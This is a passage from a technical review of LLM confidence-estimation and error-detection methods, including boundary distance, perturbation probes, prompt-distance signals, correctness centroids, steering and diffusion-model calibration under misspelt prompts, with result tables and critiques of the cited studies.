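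The tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling wrong answers from right ones on commonsense questions (CSQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). "Best competitor" is the best of ten other scores, some of which need several answers per question.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Best competitor | Closeness to weights | Boundary distance, tuned *k* |
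|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CSQA | 63.2 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama, AQuA | 72.9 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen, CSQA | 61.9 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 71.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen, AQuA | 71.7 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

Boundary distance was best or tied for best in every test, but where it led, it beat the next-best method by only 1 to 4.5 points, and AQuA has just 254 questions. Its lead over perplexity is better supported. When Liu and colleagues sampled Llama's CSQA answers at four temperatures, with five random seeds each, boundary distance averaged 68% to 69% and perplexity 62% to 63%.

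One of the competing methods, which uses the highest token probability at each step, looks faulty. It scored between 66% and 74% with Llama but almost exactly 50% on every dataset with Qwen. The models always wrote the most probable token, so this method uses the same probabilities as perplexity and should not drop to chance where perplexity works.

Nearly all of the signal comes from the runner-up token. With only that alternative (*k* = 1), the AUROC for Llama on CSQA was 68.6%, compared with 69.2% for 1,000 alternatives and 68.2% for the entire vocabulary. Boundary distance may do better than perplexity because it keeps growing as a token's probability approaches 1. Tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 contribute almost equally to perplexity, but if a single alternative holds the remaining probability, their score differences are 6.9 and 11.5. If this explains the gain, the score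 difference should work about as well without being divided by any lengths. The paper's comparison doesn't include the undivided difference, so the gain may have little to do with geometry.

The classifier studies left open whether wrong answers lie closer to the boundary. Here they tend to, but with an AUROC of 69%, a randomly chosen wrong answer still lies further away than a randomly chosen right one nearly a third of the time. Liu and colleagues also report that the advantage shrinks on trivia questions, where answers are often only a few tokens long. Averaging over a long chain of reasoning may therefore be an important part of why the score works.

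### Pushing the hidden state towards another token

Instead of calculating the distance, one can push a hidden state and see how the probabilities respond. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* does this with a method called CCPS. For each token in an answer:

1. Take the final hidden state that produced the token.
2. Find the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest.
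3. Move the hidden state along this direction in five equal steps, up to a total of 20 units, and recompute the token probabilities each time.
4. Record how the outputs change, including how far the state has to move before a different token comes top.

A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns these records into a confidence score for the whole answer without changing the language model.

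With a linear last layer, the direction in step 2 is proportional to

$$\sum_j p_j\,(w_j-w_i)$$

where *i* is the token the model wrote. If only one alternative has a noticeable probability, this points straight at the boundary between the two tokens, and the distance moved before the switch is the boundary distance. With several likely alternatives, the route is less direct and the distance can only be longer. So CCPS and the boundary score of Liu and colleagues measure much the same thing, except that CCPS keeps the actual distance and passes it to a trained classifier along with many other features.

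The algebra also limits what "stability" can mean here. Each step changes every token's score by a fixed amount without rerunning the earlier layers, so the perturbed outputs contain no information that wasn't already in the original hidden state and the last layer's weights. The steps may still make that information easier for a small classifier to use.

The next table compares CCPS with two other trained methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. LitCab learns a correction to the token scores, and calibration tuning trains the language model to judge its own answers. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, both in percent.

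| Instruction-tuned model | LitCab | Calibration tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.6 / 63.6 | 21.5 / 57.3 | 4.5 / 67.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 49.7 / 68.0 | 20.4 / 56.6 | 4.2 / 74.0 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 32.2 / 60.1 | 17.8 / 54.3 | 4.5 / 77.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 48.4 / 70.3 | 38.0 / 49.9 | 4.6 / 77.8 |

CCPS was trained on other question-answering datasets, so its good calibration here does not come only from fitting the test questions. Its lead was smaller when the models wrote their answers in full. It still had the lowest ECE for all four models (6.7% to 8.7%), but calibration tuning had a higher AUROC for the two smallest.

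Some of LitCab's calibration figures can't be right, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain. The paper also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE. On ordinary MMLU questions, LitCab's reported ECE for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is 43.2%, so the Brier score must be at least 18.7%, but the table lists 15.9%. The figures for the 14-billion-parameter model conflict in the same way. The AUROC gains don't depend on these numbers and are better evidence for the method.

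A feature-importance analysis found that the spread of the original token probabilities, the margin between the top two tokens after the push, and the distance to the switch were all important to the classifier. It can't show how well the classifier would do without the pushes. Measuring that requires training the classifier on the unperturbed outputs alone, and the algebra gives a good reason to run that comparison.

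### Distance from answerable prompts

Boundary distance takes no account of whether a prompt is unusual. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, measures how far a prompt's vector is from those of prompts that have an answer, before the model writes anything. Du averaged the last-layer hidden states over each prompt's tokens, centred them, and calculated the cosine distance to the average answerable prompt of the same form. The unanswerable prompts differ from answerable ones in a single element:

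- Mathematics (50 pairs): "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" becomes "What is the last Fibonacci number?"
- Code (30 pairs): a question about the maximum of a list becomes one about the maximum of an empty list.
- Facts (10 pairs): a question about the capital of France becomes one about its capital in 2050.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The *p*-value is the share of random relabellings that produced a gap between the two kinds of prompt at least as large as the one observed.

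| Form | AUROC for unanswerable prompts (%) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78 to 84 | Below 0.0001 for all three models |
| Code | 77 to 82 | 0.008 for Qwen, 0.11 and 0.16 for the others |
| Facts | 66 to 71 | 0.36 to 0.57 |

The AUROCs for facts are not distinguishable from chance. They look better because Du measures each answerable prompt against an average that includes that prompt, and with only ten prompts, this makes answerable prompts look noticeably closer. The relabelling test accounts for this by recalculating the average each time, and it found gaps as large as the real one in 36% to 57% of cases. However, ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

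A prompt's position depended much more on its form than on whether it could be answered. Mathematical, factual and code prompts occupied separate regions in all three models. The average positions of mathematical and factual prompts had a cosine of about −0.84, so they pointed in nearly opposite directions, though Du calls them nearly orthogonal. Centring partly explains this, since subtracting the overall average from two groups of equal size always leaves their averages exactly opposite.

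Form may explain much of the mathematical result too. In all three models, the same 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematical prompts were closer to the average factual prompt than to the average mathematical one. One asks for 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. That prompt contains a factual question, and a model could answer it with a recent count, so the distance may reflect the mixed subject rather than the lack of an answer. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable prompts may simply contain unusual words. The difference was largest in the early layers 2 to 5. BERT's early layers were also the best at distinguishing texts from other datasets in Chiang and Lee's experiments.

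A prompt's distance from the average did not determine how the models responded. The prompts about the next prime after the largest prime and the value of π for a square were among the furthest from the average in both Llama and Qwen. Qwen correctly replied that they were undefined, while Llama gave an answer. This distance can therefore flag a risk, but the response depends on the model's training.

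Repeated sampling did badly on the mathematical prompts, with AUROCs of 30% to 62%, because the models tended to give the same wrong answer all five times. As with shuffled sentences, a stable answer did not indicate reliability.

### Two centroids for right and wrong answers

When answers are labelled as correct or incorrect, one can look directly for the part of the hidden state that separates them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confidence Manifold* for eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. All are instruction-tuned except the three smallest, which are GPT-2 models. The main dataset was TruthfulQA, which contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They gave each model a question with one of these answers and recorded the hidden state of the last token.

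A linear probe trained on these hidden states distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 80% to 97% on new questions. The researchers then reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions, chosen for how strongly they vary with correctness. In every model, performance peaked with two to eight dimensions and fell with more. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the AUROC was 75.8% with three dimensions and 62.1% with 32.

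Within these dimensions, a trained probe had hardly any advantage over simply calculating the average vector of the correct answers, $\mu_c$, and of the incorrect ones, $\mu_i$. In nine models, the two methods differed by at most 2 points. A new vector *x* gets the confidence

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

This has an advantage over an ordinary linear head, because the confidence falls as a vector moves parallel to the boundary and away from the averages. If the two averages are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a vector at (2, 2) gets a confidence of 0.80, and one at (2, 6) gets 0.65. A linear head would give both the same confidence. The confidence is also capped, because the difference between the two distances can't exceed the distance between the averages. With averages 2 units apart, the cap is 0.88, so the confidence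 can't get close to 1 even far from the training data. However, the AUROCs don't show whether the confidences match actual accuracy.

How the centroids compare with the models' outputs depends heavily on the dataset. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 48% in one comparison and 64% in another, while the centroids reached 93%. On three more ordinary datasets (science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims), P(True) scored 93% to 95% and the centroids 91% to 97%. So reading the hidden states helped most on TruthfulQA, where widespread misconceptions make wrong answers seem right. Such questions aren't necessarily unfamiliar to the model, and their wrong answers may even be very common in the training data.

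Centroids and probes fitted to one dataset often failed on others. Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 39–66% on the three other datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised this to 73–91% for the instruction-tuned models, but only to 50–56% for GPT-2. Cho and colleagues note that their GPT-2 models are both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

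The findings are also limited because researchers supplied the answers. A model may represent "Sydney" as wrong when it reads it as the answer to a question about Australia's capital, but this doesn't show that its hidden states would also indicate the error when the model wrote "Sydney" itself.

### Predicting errors and changing them

A probe can predict errors from a feature that has nothing to do with how the model produces its answers. The prompt's form may be such a feature in Du's experiment. Steering tests whether a feature has a causal role by adding a vector to the hidden states and observing what the model writes. Steering the last layer can tell us little, because any vector that changes the differences between scores must also change the confidence. Steering earlier layers is more informative because the rest of the network could compensate for the added vector.

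Cho and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model at layer 20 of 28, along the direction their probe had found, and had it answer 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with steering towards "incorrect" and 52% with equally strong steering towards "correct". Steering in a random direction changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In six models, steering along the learned direction changed the error rate by 2.8 to 10 points.

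This is good evidence that the direction influences the answers, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for the model's errors. Even the strongest push towards "correct" left more than half of the answers wrong, in a model where the probe's AUROC was 94%. Larger pushes might correct more answers, or might damage the text.

They also erased the direction from the hidden states, which reduced a probe's AUROC to about 50%. They describe the direction as necessary, but this result only shows that it is necessary for the probe. The erasure method removes what a linear probe can use, so the probe would fall to chance whether or not the model depends on the direction to answer correctly. Their third method, distributed alignment search, looks for a small subspace where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. It worked best with one to five dimensions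 in the five models tested. They treat this as an upper limit on the number of dimensions involved, although a larger subspace may also do worse because it is harder to fit.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ask whether features with a known causal role are also better predictors of correctness when prompts change. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. To solve it, a model could work out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. They use the same kind of search to find where the hidden states of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) encode such intermediate results, and then predict errors in two ways:

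- Counterfactual simulation copies this part of the hidden state from the test prompt into several other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the correct method would require, the answer to the test prompt is probably right.
- Value probing trains a linear classifier to read the intermediate result and uses the classifier's confidence. A low value means that the hidden state lies near a boundary between two possible results or outside the familiar regions.

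The researchers then altered the prompts without changing the task. The table shows AUROCs, in percent, for telling right answers from wrong ones on four of the ten altered sets. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Accuracy | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price bounds, new currency format | 96 → 91 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 77.7 | 85.6 |
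| Choosing one of two names, new language | 98 → 83 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 99.7 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65 → 55 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97 → 92 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 77.2 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten sets. Testing a probe only on familiar prompts can be misleading. On the price task, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 95.5% to 62.7% when the currency format changed.

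The case for causal features is less clear than the main result suggests. Value probing also uses them, but it did worse than output confidence on the name task. Counterfactual simulation runs the model once for every prompt that receives the copied state, whereas output confidence needs only one run. A fairer baseline would use the same number of runs on paraphrases or repeated answers. In one setting, where the researchers lengthened the prompts of the instruction task, the confidence of the answer tokens scored 93.1% and simulation scored 86.0%. Simulation also requires knowing in advance how the model solves the task, which is why it did less well on exam questions from many subjects.

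Huang and colleagues also found features that strongly affect the output but predict errors poorly. Some early-layer features were like this, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. For example, if a model always read the item's price correctly and made all its mistakes in the comparison, changing the price would change the answer, but the price's representation could not be used to detect a mistake. Showing that a feature affects the output therefore does not show that it would be a useful warning signal.

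### Misspelt prompts and further training

Diffusion language models provide the clearest case of confidence failing to follow accuracy under perturbation. These models start with an answer in which every token is masked and fill in the tokens they are most certain about first. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested LLaDA, an instruction-tuned diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 400 school maths problems before and after swapping characters in the text.

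| | Original problems | Misspelt problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56.0 | 37.3 |
| Average confidence (%) | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| ECE (%) | 42.8 | 61.0 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers (%) | 66.6 | 57.5 |

Accuracy fell by nearly 19 points and confidence by less than one, so the model became even more overconfident. Yet a simple classifier could use the model's hidden states to tell misspelt problems from the originals with an AUROC above 99%. An edit can be this detectable and barely change confidence if it moves the hidden states mostly along the boundaries between tokens, though Yadav and colleagues did not measure boundary distance. Their own explanation is that the model turns the garbled problem into a coherent but different one and solves that consistently.

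They trained a small classifier on 200 labelled problems to predict whether an answer was correct from the average hidden state of its tokens. In the experiment that trains a generative model on a single task, they also used LoRA to train LLaDA on 200 misspelt problems, so that its predictions matched those it had made for the unedited versions. The results below are percentages for misspelt problems.

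| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 37.2 | 61.0 | 57.5 |
| Confidence with temperature scaling | 37.2 | 13.3 | 57.5 |
| Detector of misspelt prompts | 37.2 | 1.2 | 53.3 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 37.2 | 12.3 | 66.5 |
| Confidence after LoRA training | 40.5 | 58.1 | 63.7 |
| Classifier after LoRA training | 40.5 | 12.0 | 68.8 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | 37.2 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
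| Agreement among ten extra answers | 37.2 | 11.7 | 84.2 |

The detector's tiny ECE is another example of good calibration without usefulness.

A score based only on the prompt can improve the AUROC by identifying harder questions, because the AUROC compares answers to different questions. In Yadav and colleagues' own results, a classifier that used only the prompt's hidden states reached 64.7%. They argue that a prompt-only score can't improve the ranking because it is the same for every possible answer to a question, but that would be true if the task were to choose among several answers to one question. The misspelling detector failed because detecting typos in a problem does little to predict whether those particular typos will make the answer wrong.

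The hidden states contain some information about correctness that the confidence leaves out, but it is not easy to extract. The classifier improved the AUROC on five of eleven datasets and lowered it by 7 points on another. On the maths problems, it helped with three of four random draws of the typos. Asking the model for one more answer worked better than the classifier.

LLaMA 3, an ordinary generative model with 8 billion parameters, had a similar gap between its confidence and its hidden states on the misspelt problems. Its confidence had an AUROC of 62.8%, while a classifier on its hidden states reached 72.1%. LLaMA 3 was also badly overconfident, with an ECE of 57.6%. Only 2.2% of its errors had a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.2% of LLaDA's, but this exaggerates the difference between the models because LLaMA 3's confidence values were only slightly lower.

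Yadav and colleagues say that LoRA training restores accuracy but not the ranking of answers, yet the AUROC of the model's confidence rose by about 6 points, roughly two-thirds of what the hidden-state classifier gained. The model remained severely overconfident, and a classifier on its hidden states still outperformed its confidence. In this one case, the gap between hidden states and confidence shrank with further training but did not disappear.

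Training a model to match its own earlier predictions is quite different from ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples, which pushes apart hidden states with different labels. This separation could make distance from the boundary a better guide to errors, or it could move wrong answers further from the boundary along with the right ones. Finding out would require calculating the same scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning.
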